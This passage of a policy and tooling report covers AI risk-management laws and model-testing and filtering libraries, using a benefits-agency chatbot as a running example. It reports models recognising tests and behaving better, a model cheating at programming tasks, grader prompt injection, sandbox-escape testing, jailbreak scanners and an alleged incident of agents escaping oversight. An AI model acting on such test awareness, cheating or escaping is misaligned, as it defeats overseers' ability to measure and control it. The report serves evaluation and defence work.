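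The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) contained a separate defence. To use it, a company had to prove that it had discovered and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to prove that it otherwise complied with both NIST's guide and ISO/IEC 42001, with an equivalent or stricter framework, or with one the attorney general had designated.

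No company had the chance to use it. The legislature had already delayed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 when Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court in April. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The attorney general then confirmed that he would not enforce the original law that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

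The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, has no defence based on following NIST's guide or any other framework. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though xAI's challenge could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). An organisation must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the organisation must explain the system's role within 30 days, and they can ask it to correct wrong data and have a person review the decision. It must also keep records for three years to prove compliance. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, but until 2030 the attorney general must usually allow 60 days to fix it if he thinks that is possible.

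The new law covers decisions about public benefits, but not a chatbot that only gives information, as long as nobody intends it for such decisions and its usage policy forbids them. If a Colorado agency used the chatbot to score claimants' eligibility, the agency would have to send notices and arrange reviews, even if it had completed NIST's subcategories.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* plays down the loss of the defence, arguing that clearer duties make one less necessary. The new duties do offer more legal certainty, since a company can check whether it sent a notice within 30 days far more easily than whether it took "reasonable care". However, they do not require testing before launch, so an organisation could meet them with a system it has never tested.

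### California's duty to explain

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The benefits agency is not such a developer, but its model supplier might be.

*California § 22757.12* (Counsel Stack, 2025) requires each of these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must cover ten matters, the first being how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part.

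SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach, but doesn't require it to adopt NIST's guide or any other standard. Once the developer publishes a framework that commits it to a practice, however, it must carry out that practice. It also may not make a materially false statement about its compliance, unless the statement was made reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general enforces the law, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), and BillTrack50 (2025) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer covered, so bad publicity may be the greater deterrent.

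This arrangement gives developers an incentive to keep their commitments vague. A developer that writes only that standards will "inform" its work has almost no promise to break, unlike one that promises a specific test at a specific threshold. CIO Dive reported that OpenAI's published framework, which the company described as a response to SB 53, will be informed by national and international risk management standards. A reader would need the rest of the document to tell whether that commits the company to anything.

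Publication at least lets outsiders make comparisons. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), by researchers from Oxford, the AI Standards Hub and other institutions, systematically compares developers' safety frameworks with international risk management standards. A bill in the US Congress would go further than California. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), it would require developers to incorporate widely accepted standards into their frameworks, meet minimum requirements and undergo an independent audit every year.

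### Europe's presumption, and the standards it is waiting for

The EU's AI Act gives standards the strongest legal role. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data and keep technical documentation, among other duties. The Act states these duties broadly, and European standards bodies are writing the details. Osborne (2025) explains in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that if a system conforms to a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that it meets the requirements that the standard covers.

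European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and the EU then lists them in its Official Journal. A provider assesses its system against the standard, in some cases with an outside body, and keeps the results as proof. A system that meets the standard is presumed to comply, so a regulator who disagrees has to show why it falls short. A provider can demonstrate compliance some other way, but it then has to make the whole argument itself. Failure to meet the legal duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 does not bring the presumption of compliance, since that standard is not on the EU's list. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models can use the EU Code of Practice to demonstrate compliance, but it does not bring the presumption either.

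The standards are late. The Commission originally asked for them by April 2025. That month, Osborne expected them to be ready before the main high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In October 2025 the two standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, adopted emergency measures to have the key standards available in the last quarter of 2026, about a year and a half after the original deadline.

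In response to the delay, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to tie the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other guidance, with final dates by which the duties would apply regardless. For uses that the Act lists, such as law enforcement, the duties would start no later than 2 December 2027, instead of in August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they would start no later than 2 August 2028, instead of in August 2027. Meanwhile, a company that builds to a draft standard gets no presumption of conformity and may have to redo the work when the text changes.

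A European version of the benefits chatbot would mainly have to identify itself as AI, because it only informs people. If it began to assess who qualifies for a payment, it would become high-risk and the standards would matter a great deal. Osborne notes that suppliers of open-source components, other than general-purpose models, do not have to give high-risk providers written documentation, so the agency would have to work out for itself what its free test software measures.

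### Examiners, customers and the White House accord

Banks face more direct pressure because examiners visit them and ask questions. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for examiners reviewing a bank's AI. The framework groups sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Assurance covers evidence that controls keep working, including tests, documents and internal audits.

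The OCC suggests stricter controls as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple the technology. For example, a basic rule-following agent that can start payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. By the same reasoning, the benefits chatbot would need much closer attention once it could submit claims.

The examiners' framework is illustrative and sets no penalties. It has force because the OCC's general powers let examiners tell a bank to correct a weakness and let the agency take formal action over unsafe practices. A bank that had worked through the financial version of NIST's guide would have plenty of evidence to show examiners. But the OCC does not require banks to define a separate risk appetite for AI, so each bank decides how much failure to accept under its existing limits.

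Customers can apply similar pressure through contracts. Lowenstein Sandler's *Preparing for High-Risk AI Uses, California Deadlines, and Federal Interest* advises companies to send suppliers questionnaires and to write audit rights, safety warranties and notice of model changes into contracts. The benefits agency could ask which guide its supplier follows, then request the test results for conversations about self-harm. A supplier with no answer might lose the sale, and one that answered falsely might face a claim for breach of contract. But a small agency renting a popular model may lack the bargaining power to insist.

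The White House is trying to organise outside checks without a statute. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. The companies must therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Until the standards appear, nobody can tell whether an audit will examine how a model behaves or only whether a company has a safety team and procedures. The accord is not a law, but a company that missed a deadline would risk embarrassment and the government's displeasure.

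### Real adoption or better paperwork

Supporters of legal rewards reasonably argue that a company will test more if testing also reduces its legal risk, because testing costs money and mostly benefits other people. A legal defence can also remove a reason not to look for faults, since a company that finds one would otherwise be creating evidence against itself.

The opposing argument is that companies will produce whatever is easiest to show. Driscoll advises lawyers to have their clients build a "paper trail" organised around the items the Texas attorney general can demand. Lowenstein Sandler tells companies that regulators expect "visible progress and a credible improvement narrative". Shook, Hardy & Bacon describes Colorado's old approach as "papering defenses". These firms advise clients on legal risk, so their focus on documents is unsurprising. Still, companies take such advice, and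 they can follow it without making their systems safer.

How well paperwork shows that safety work was done depends on what it must contain. The benefits agency could write a policy on self-harm in an afternoon, but it cannot honestly report its rate of unsafe replies without running a test. A record of a fault that the agency found and fixed is even harder to produce without doing the work, so I think a defence should require both discovery and repair, as Colorado's did. On a close reading, the Texas defence requires only discovery, and repair counts under the separate 60-day notice rule. Greenberg Traurig reads the defence more broadly, so that compliance with a guide is enough, which would reward paperwork much more.

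The evidence for either side is thin. OpenAI's framework shows that a legal duty can get a document published, but not that it changes how a company tests its models. Colorado could provide better evidence. Shook, Hardy & Bacon expects that many businesses had already adopted procedures for the June 2026 deadline and must now decide whether to keep them. Nobody seems to have counted how many have done so. If most dropped the procedures once the legal reward disappeared, that would suggest that the reward had driven adoption and that the procedures had not become habit.

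No court or regulator appears to have applied a defence based on an AI risk management guide. Colorado's defence never took effect. In Texas, nobody faced a suit or a penalty under the state's AI Act in its first six months, according to Driscoll. Texas sued OpenAI in October 2026 under its older deceptive trade practices laws, partly over claims that ChatGPT had encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). The AI Act's defence covers only actions under that Act, so following NIST's profile would not give OpenAI the same protection from those claims.

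The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, was running for the US Senate when he sued OpenAI, with heavy financial backing for his campaign from Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI. Klibanoff (2026) notes in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Texas had taken no action against Musk over his chatbot. When one elected official decides whom to sue, a company cannot easily predict how much its compliance work will protect it.

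California also turned to older laws after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant and court orders to change the company's practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has said it is strengthening its safeguards, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

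Both suits suggest that a company's public claims about safety may currently expose it to more legal risk than its failure to follow a guide. Texas had already used its consumer law this way in 2024, in a settlement with the healthcare AI company Pieces Technologies. Driscoll reports that the company had to disclose its accuracy figures and the method behind them, and tell customers about its product's known limitations. If the benefits agency's supplier advertises that it "follows NIST", the agency should ask for the same information.

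## How test libraries measure safety, and who maintains them

Once the benefits agency has written its test messages and decided what counts as an unsafe reply, it can ask its supplier for test results or produce its own with a test library. The UK AI Security Institute's library, Inspect, is a good example to follow step by step, partly because developers have built other safety tools on it.

### One test in Inspect

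A test in Inspect, called a "task", combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The UK AI Security Institute illustrates this with the Sally-Anne test, a psychological test of whether someone can recognise another person's false belief. One row of the dataset describes people walking in and out of rooms while one of them moves some boots, then asks where the boots were at first. The row also contains the right answer, "bathtub". The solver is the series of steps that produces an answer. Here it prompts the model to reason step by step, collects its answer and has it criticise its own work. The scorer then checks whether the final answer contains the right fact.

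The agency's test would have the same parts, plus tools if the chatbot can look things up.

| Part | Takes in | Gives out | In the chatbot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | A table that the tester has written | Samples, each with an input and a target | 200 messages from invented claimants, each with a description of a safe reply |
| Solver | The input of one sample | The model's finished answer | Adds the agency's instructions, sends the message and collects the reply |
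| Tools | A request from the model | The result of an action | Look up an invented claim and return its status |
| Sandbox | A command or file from a tool | The output, produced in isolation | Unnecessary until the chatbot runs code or handles files |
| Scorer | The answer and the target | A score | Marks the reply safe or unsafe |
| Log | Everything that happened in the run | A file that people can search and reread | Lets a clinician read every reply marked unsafe |

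The target can be an exact answer or guidance for the grader. For the man who can't see the point of going on, the target might be that a safe reply responds to the possible risk of suicide, gives a crisis number and doesn't promise a call that nobody will make.

The solver has to reproduce the real chatbot, with the same model version, instructions and guidance pages, because testing the rented model without the agency's instructions would measure a different system. The test should also include conversations of several turns, because some people mention their distress only after asking about a payment.

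Isolation is easy to get wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* warns that setting up a sandbox does not move the tools into it. Inspect runs a tool's own code inside the main test program and isolates only the work that the tool explicitly sends to the sandbox. By default, Inspect also generates a configuration that cuts off the network for Docker, a common program for running software in isolated containers. A tester who writes a custom configuration, even just to limit memory, replaces the whole default, and Docker then allows outgoing internet access unless the tester turns it off.

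Isolation during testing would matter if the agency's chatbot became an agent that opened uploaded documents and submitted claims. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute, divides isolation into limits on the tools a model can use, its ability to break into the host computer, and its access to the network. For high-risk tests, the toolkit offers virtual machines, which separate the agent from the host more strongly than containers do. In March 2026 the institute introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of their containers, so evaluators can check a sandbox's security instead of assuming it.

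### When a model grades the replies

Software can check for "bathtub" by comparing text, but safe replies to a person in distress can take too many forms for that to work. Clinicians could read all 200 conversations, but at two minutes each, that would take almost seven hours for every version of the chatbot. Many testers therefore use another language model as the grader.

Inspect puts the claimant's message, the chatbot's reply and the target into one prompt, with instructions for the grader to reason about the reply and finish with C for correct or I for incorrect. It then converts the last grade in the grader's output to 1 or 0.

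According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading*, the model under test grades itself if the tester doesn't name a grader. The Sally-Anne example doesn't name one. A chatbot that answers a suicidal man with only a payment date may well approve that reply when grading it. The agency can avoid this by naming a grader from a different company, or by choosing a setting that produces an error when no grader is named.

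Grades for borderline replies can also change from one run to the next, since models usually choose their words with some randomness. Reducing the randomness helps but doesn't always make the grades consistent. Because the grader reads the chatbot's reply, text inside that reply could also influence the grade. Inspect marks the beginning and end of each field with a random code created after the chatbot answers, so the reply cannot contain convincing fake markers.

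Microsoft checks the automatic graders in PyRIT, its security testing library, against human judgements. Its measures include precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful replies that the grader flags. Suppose clinicians find 12 unsafe replies among the agency's 200, and the grader flags 15, including nine of those 12. The grader's precision is 60% and its recall 75%. It missed three unsafe replies and flagged six safe ones, but the agency would not notice this if it compared only the totals, because the grader's rate of 7.5% is close to the clinicians' 6%.

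In Inspect, several graders can vote on an answer. A grade wins only if more than half of them give it, and the library can also calculate how closely they agree, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* describes. But models trained on similar text may all misread indirect language in the same way and agree on a wrong grade.

Sometimes the grader gives no usable verdict. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* describes a run of four samples with one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one technical error and one grade that the software cannot read. Inspect reports an accuracy of 50% because it leaves out the last two. That is reasonable if the missing samples are typical of the rest, but in the agency's test they might not be, since a grader could refuse to grade the conversations that describe self-harm most graphically. If 20 of the 200 replies went unscored and 12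 of the other 180 were unsafe, Inspect would report an unsafe rate of 6.7%. The true rate could be from 6%, if all 20 were safe, to 16%, if none were. The agency should publish the number of unscored replies next to the rate.

### How precise is a rate of 6%?

Suppose clinicians have checked every grade, and 12 of the 200 replies are unsafe. The observed rate, *p*, is 6%. Another 200 messages of the same kind would probably give a slightly different rate. The standard error measures how much the rate would typically vary between such samples:

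√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.06 × 0.94/200) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, so it runs from about 2.7% to 9.3%. If the agency repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. With 1,000 conversations a month that mention self-harm, this interval means between 27 and 93 unsafe replies a month.

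How precise the estimate needs to be depends on the decision. If the agency's limit is 1%, 200 conversations are plenty to show that the chatbot isn't ready, because even the bottom of the interval is well above that limit. But they are too few to judge a small improvement. If engineers rewrite the instructions and the next 200 messages produce eight unsafe replies, the rate falls from 6% to 4%. The standard error of that difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

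To estimate a rate near 6% to within one point either way, the agency would need

*n* = 1.96² × 0.06 × 0.94/0.01² ≈ 2,170 conversations

That is almost eleven times as many, because halving the margin requires four times the sample. At two minutes per reply, a clinician would need about 72 hours to read them all. The agency could instead have a model grade every reply and have clinicians check a random sample and any replies the model flags.

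The simple formula works badly when failures are rare. If none of 200 replies is unsafe, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the agency had proved the chatbot perfectly safe. The UK AI Security Institute recommends using the Wilson interval instead for pass-or-fail scores. It gives a range of 0% to 1.9% for no failures in 200, and 3.5% to 10.2% for 12 failures.

Both calculations also assume that the conversations are independent. Test writers often produce 200 messages by wording each of 20 situations in ten ways, and a chatbot that mishandles one wording will tend to mishandle the others. If the correlation between replies to the same situation were 0.3, the standard error would rise from 1.7 points to about 3.2. Inspect can calculate a "clustered" standard error that allows for this, but the tester has to specify which messages belong together. The clustered standard error still doesn't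 account for mistakes by the grader or differences between test messages and real ones, and running more tests of the same kind would not reduce either.

### The engineering around the library

An agency testing a simple chatbot can run Inspect on a laptop. A laboratory testing whether an agent can hack into computers needs much more, and on 18 June 2026 the Institute published a guide to the rest of its equipment and methods. UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* points out that researchers also need somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit their calls to model providers, and computers to host models. Most teams build all this from scratch and rarely document it. The Playbook has five layers:

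- **Evaluate** is the testing framework, built so that people can repeat a test and compare models from different providers.
- **Isolate** matches the containment to the danger of the work.
- **Connect** sits between researchers and model providers, so that the organisation can audit the calls and control the cost.
- **Run** is the researcher's working platform: the machine, data and computing power, and a route to a finished application.
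- **Scale** supplies supercomputer-sized capacity for the largest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

The agency rents its model, so it doesn't need Scale, and it could keep Isolate simple until the chatbot starts taking actions. Connect would be useful from the start. A run of 2,170 single-turn conversations with three graders makes 8,680 model calls. The agency could check its record of those calls to see whether the supplier had changed the model during the run.

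Teams can adopt one layer at a time, and the Institute links to open-source code where it exists. This reduces the engineering work needed for serious testing. Teams still need clinicians who can recognise an unsafe reply, and a benefits agency would probably find it harder to get clinicians than computing infrastructure.

### What other tools measure

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests for worrying behaviour in unscripted conversations. It uses three models. An "auditor" reads a short scenario description, known as a seed, then invents a user and talks to the "target", the model under test, for up to 30 turns. If the target resists, the auditor can go back and try a different approach. A "judge" reads the conversation and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as deception or sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users against their interests. Meridian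 Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, and the judge must cite the messages behind each score. One seed tests for sycophancy towards a person in a manic episode, and the agency could write a similar one about a claimant in despair.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) cautions that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, since the absolute values depend on how many of the seeds could provoke the behaviour at all. The scores are not failure rates, because an agency that added 50 harmless scenarios would get a better average from the same chatbot. For the 2026 results, two auditors each ran 181 seeds on every model, and three judges scored each of the 362 conversations. The resulting 1,086 scores per model contain much less information than 1,086 independent tests would, because six scores come from each seed, just as the ten wordings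 all came from one situation. Meridian Labs recommends a companion tool, Petri Bloom, for repeatable measurements of a single behaviour.

Security tools look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) describes NVIDIA's garak as a broad scanner that probes a model for information leaks and ways around its safeguards, while PyRIT lets a security team script attacks that take several turns. The agency could use either open-source tool to test whether a determined person can get the chatbot to reveal another claimant's details, but an attack success rate has little bearing on how the chatbot treats a desperate claimant who isn't trying to trick it.

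NIST's Dioptra is a platform for running experiments on AI models. Researchers can use it to measure, for instance, how much an image classifier's accuracy drops when someone tampers with the images. It stores the settings and results so that others can repeat the experiment. NIST offers it to support the Measure function of its risk management guide.

With Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360, the agency could compare the rates of unsafe replies to fluent and less fluent writers, but it would need a larger sample. If four of 100 replies to fluent messages and eight of 100 replies to less fluent ones were unsafe, the four-point gap would have a standard error of about 3.4 points, so chance could explain it.

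| Tool | What it examines | Main result | Use to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Any task that the tester defines | A score with its uncertainty | Rate of unsafe replies |
| Petri | Behaviour in improvised conversations | Scores on up to 38 dimensions, with transcripts | Finding failures that nobody thought to test |
| garak and PyRIT | Resistance to attack | Weaknesses and how often attacks succeed | Protecting claimants' data |
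| Dioptra | A model's performance under attack or other changes | Repeatable experiment records | Limited, unless it trains its own models |
| Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 | Differences between groups | Gaps in rates or errors | Checking whether some claimants get worse replies |

The agency would do best to start with Petri, or with clinicians improvising conversations, to find out how the chatbot fails. It could then build a fixed Inspect test for those failures and measure how often they happen. If it started with a fixed test, it would be testing only for failures its staff had already imagined.

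### Why a good score may not hold in real use

A model that has seen a test's questions and answers in training can score well by remembering them. In February 2026 OpenAI said SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems, had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. Test writers have responded by using new problems or hiding the answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals*, a catalogue of ready-made tests, includes one that keeps collecting new problems from programming competitions. A version of SWE-bench Pro, another test, hides each project's history and blocks the code-sharing site GitHub so an agent cannot look up the fix during the test.

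The agency is better placed than the people who run public programming tests, because it can write its own messages and keep them private. But every run sends those messages to the supplier, so the contract should forbid the supplier from training on them. The agency should still replace some of the messages each year.

Models can also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic found in January 2026 that many capable models do this, and tried to make Petri's conversations look more natural. It rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that sent implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Among Claude models, the two measures together cut the rate of visible test awareness by a median of 47.3%, compared with 21.7% for the new seeds alone and 37.2% for the classifier alone. Substantial awareness remained, and Anthropic had worked mainly on cases where it appeared in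 a model's written reasoning, though a model might recognise a test without writing that down.

As a side effect of the changes, some models no longer took the opportunities for bad behaviour that Anthropic had planted, apparently because the more ordinary material around those opportunities obscured them. A lower rate of misbehaviour in a realistic test can therefore mean that the model is safer or just that the opportunities were better hidden, and someone has to read the transcripts to find out which.

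In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri test and one from real use, and asked it to pick out the test. This measure of realism doesn't rely on what the tested model writes about its situation. If the judge couldn't tell the transcripts apart, it would choose wrongly about half the time. With ordinary Petri tests of coding agents, it chose wrongly only 4.6% of the time. The figure rose to 32.8% when the auditor could copy real instructions, tool descriptions and code.

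It is less clear how much this distorts the results. In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated at its programming tasks about as often in the more realistic tests as in the less realistic ones. That is mildly reassuring, but the experiment covered one kind of cheating in one main model, and even the more realistic tests were fairly easy to spot. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether a situation is real or a test.

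Another of their results is more worrying for the agency. Among real conversations, the judge was more likely to mistake harmful or unusual ones for tests. It judged conversations with people in unusual or vulnerable situations less realistic than ordinary programming sessions. A chatbot might therefore misidentify a real cry for help as a test. That could help the claimant if the chatbot behaves more carefully in tests, but nobody should rely on it.

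Chat has also proved harder to imitate than programming. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that a specially built generator wrote single messages that were hard to tell from real ones, but giving it to a Petri auditor did not make long test conversations more realistic. For coding agents, an add-on called Dish now runs the model inside the software it would have in real use. Meridian Labs expects the model to behave more like the deployed agent in these tests. The agency can do something similar by using test accounts to send its test messages through the actual website instead of directly to the supplier's model.

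In mid-2026 the UK AI Security Institute showed that raising the usual caps on computing power in tests changed both the measured capability of agents and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. A test that stops an agent early may therefore understate what the agent could do for a user with more money or time. The agency should test a claim-submitting agent with at least as much time and computing power as it would have in use.

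After launch, the agency can have staff read a random sample of real conversations, with privacy safeguards, so nobody has to imitate claimants. But only one conversation in a thousand mentions self-harm, so a random sample of 2,000 would contain about two. The agency would have to search for likely cases first, and it would miss some indirect mentions.

### Who keeps the tests working

Inspect and Inspect Evals, the collection of tests written for it, have different maintainers. The Institute created Inspect, and Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that Inspect's creator JJ Allaire helped to found, now hosts it. In 2024, Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been writing the same tests independently, which left the tests without review by others. The Institute set up Inspect Evals with Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit, and the Vector Institute. Arcadia Impact then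 ran it under contract. Jay, who headed technology and standards for Inspect Evals at the time, conceded that the arrangement was confusing.

Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the collection. According to Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* (2026), the project accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Anyone else can report a fault and upload the logs that demonstrate it. They can also add their own test to a register, which links to code they maintain.

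The restriction makes the project less open to newcomers, although the licence still lets them copy and change the code. It is probably meant to save the maintainers' time. In a 2025 request on the funding site Manifund, Arcadia Impact described slow responses as a serious problem for users and contributors. It had asked the Institute to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from one and a half, but budget limits and a new tax requirement cut the number to 1.2. The contract for September to November 2025 was worth £53,000, and Arcadia Impact sought another $50,000 to cover the gap. Individual donors who allocate grants through the site provided the money, but one of them, Marius Hobbhahn, argued that a large funder should be paying hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

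These are small sums for software that government institutes use to test advanced models, and the shortage of money affected the tests. Users told Arcadia Impact that some tests crashed, while others failed silently because tools were badly configured or a model had found a way to cheat. Staff at the British and American institutes therefore repeated quality checks that the maintainers lacked the time to do. Some tests also stopped working when a package they rely on moved to a new version. Arcadia Impact raised a more dangerous possibility, that a test keeps running but behaves slightly differently and nobody notices. The agency might then see its unsafe rate fall from 6% to 4% only because the test had changed.

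Some of the work depends on individuals. Duong, a programmer, planned to spend two months improving Inspect and its related packages but stayed for seven and contributed 56 accepted changes. For five of those months he worked unpaid while looking for funding. Meridian Labs based two of its own packages on his code. His account shows how much one committed volunteer can add, and that a library's users may not know how precarious its upkeep is.

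### Compromised packages

A safety library can be a security risk. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and publishes an altered version, everyone who installs the update runs the attacker's code. Test libraries are attractive targets because the computers that run them often hold passwords for several model providers, and sometimes unreleased models or private test data.

The agency installs more than the library itself. Version 0.30.0 of Inspect Evals, released on 23 November 2026, directly requires 15 other packages, many of which require further packages. It fixes the version of only one of the 15. For the others, a fresh installation can pick up the newest version, even if that version has been compromised. The standard Docker image that Inspect uses can change in the same way, because its publisher can attach the same name to new contents.

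The US Department of Energy advises people to treat third-party AI tools as software that runs with the user's permissions. It recommends getting a tool from a source the user's institution trusts, recording its version, checking what it can read and what it can reach on the network, and reviewing it again before each update. Keeping every package at a fixed version makes test results easier to repeat, but it also keeps out security fixes, so someone at the agency has to review and install updates regularly. A separate test account with a spending limit and no access to real claims would reduce the damage if a bad package got through.

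### Can a tested company own the test?

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, a start-up whose open-source library tests chatbots and agents from many suppliers. The price was not public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). OpenAI (2026) planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies' AI agents, and promised to continue the open-source project. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the library would still support a diverse range of models and providers.

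So far, Promptfoo is still being published as promised. In November the Agent Security Index listed it as part of OpenAI and still under the MIT licence, with a release on 25 October. The free edition allows 10,000 probes a month, enough for the agency to run its 2,170 conversations several times.

An open licence protects users against the crudest kind of bias. If OpenAI changed the scoring code to favour its own models, its competitors could find and publicise the change. Users could also take the last acceptable version and develop it separately, though judging by the finances of Inspect Evals, funding that work would not be easy.

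The owner can also influence a library in ways that are harder to detect. It decides which failures deserve a new test, which grader the library uses by default and how soon the library supports a competitor's new model, and each of these can look like an ordinary product decision. The owner also sees new tests before anyone else and could train its models to pass them. There is no evidence that OpenAI has used its position in these ways, but an outsider would struggle to rule it out.

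Anthropic faced the same problem with Petri, which it has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the two best performers in Anthropic's January 2026 comparison, which used scenarios that Anthropic had written. Anthropic used judges from Google and OpenAI as well as its own, and it reported that recent Claude models showed far more awareness of being in a test than Gemini 3 Pro did. Those are signs of good faith, but competitors still had reason to doubt the choice of scenarios.

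In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs so that people would see its results as, in Anthropic's words, "neutral and credible". According to IT Brief New Zealand, developers, regulators and outside researchers have argued that trust in a result depends partly on whether the tool is independent of the companies whose models it tests. Anthropic no longer controls future versions, but most of the original scenarios and scoring rules came from Anthropic, so Petri's neutrality will also depend on how many outsiders write new ones.

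A company-owned tool can produce a fair measurement if people outside the company choose the test and the grader and can repeat the run. Ownership matters most when the result ranks the owner against its competitors, and a regulator should not base such a ranking on one company's tool alone. The agency only needs to measure how often one chatbot fails the agency's claimants. It could use Promptfoo to test an OpenAI model with little worry, as long as it wrote the messages itself, used another company's model as the grader and had clinicians check the grades.

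## How filtering libraries enforce rules while a system runs

A runtime filter can stop an unsafe reply from the benefits agency's chatbot before it reaches a claimant, if it detects the reply in time. Testing only measures how often the chatbot gives such replies. The agency can download several free filters, which differ mainly in how they turn a written policy into decisions about individual messages.

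### From a written policy to a decision

The agency first splits its policy into categories, such as signs of suicide risk, threats against staff and requests for another person's data. A classifier or a set of programmed rules then checks each message against these categories and often gives it a score. If the score is above a threshold, the system blocks the message, rewrites it, passes it to a person or logs it.

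Vague categories produce inconsistent decisions. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends writing each policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't count, and short borderline examples. For the agency, "I can't see the point of going on" could be an example that counts, and "I can't see the point of this form" one that doesn't. The guide warns against words like "generally" and advises sending ambiguous cases to a person. It also suggests testing a new policy before launch to find overly broad definitions.

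Shieldstral, a small classifier that the French company Mistral released on 4 August 2026, shows where a score comes from. The operator writes the policy as a yes/no question, such as "Does this message suggest a risk of suicide?" The model works out how likely its next word is to be "yes" or "no", and the software calculates

score = *P*(yes) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" 0.60, the score is 0.33. The message passes at a threshold of 0.5, which Mistral uses in its own tests, but not at 0.3.

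The agency must also choose where to put the filter. An input filter checks what the claimant writes, and an output filter checks the chatbot's reply before the claimant sees it. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reports that, in some internal tests, input filtering reduced unsafe replies more than output filtering did but also made the system refuse more often. An output filter gives the chatbot a chance to answer a risky message well.

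Refusing would be a poor response to the man who can't see the point of going on, because a stock refusal can itself do harm in high-risk situations, as François and colleagues point out. The agency's input filter should instead show a crisis number and alert staff, and its output filter should block a reply that contains only a payment date.

### Fixed categories, the operator's own policy, or programmed rules

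Llama Guard 4 is a classifier that Meta trained on 14 fixed categories, including violent crimes, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. It labels a message "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories the message violates. It needs only one graphics processor, and an operator can start using it without writing a policy.

Two of the categories fit the benefits chatbot badly. The self-harm category covers replies that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. A reply that ignores a man's despair and gives him a payment date does none of these, so the filter could let it through while working as designed. Another category covers specialised financial, medical or legal advice, which could include a correct explanation of who qualifies for a disability payment. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains how operators can rewrite the category descriptions, but an agency that does so departs from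 the definitions the model was trained on and should test the model again.

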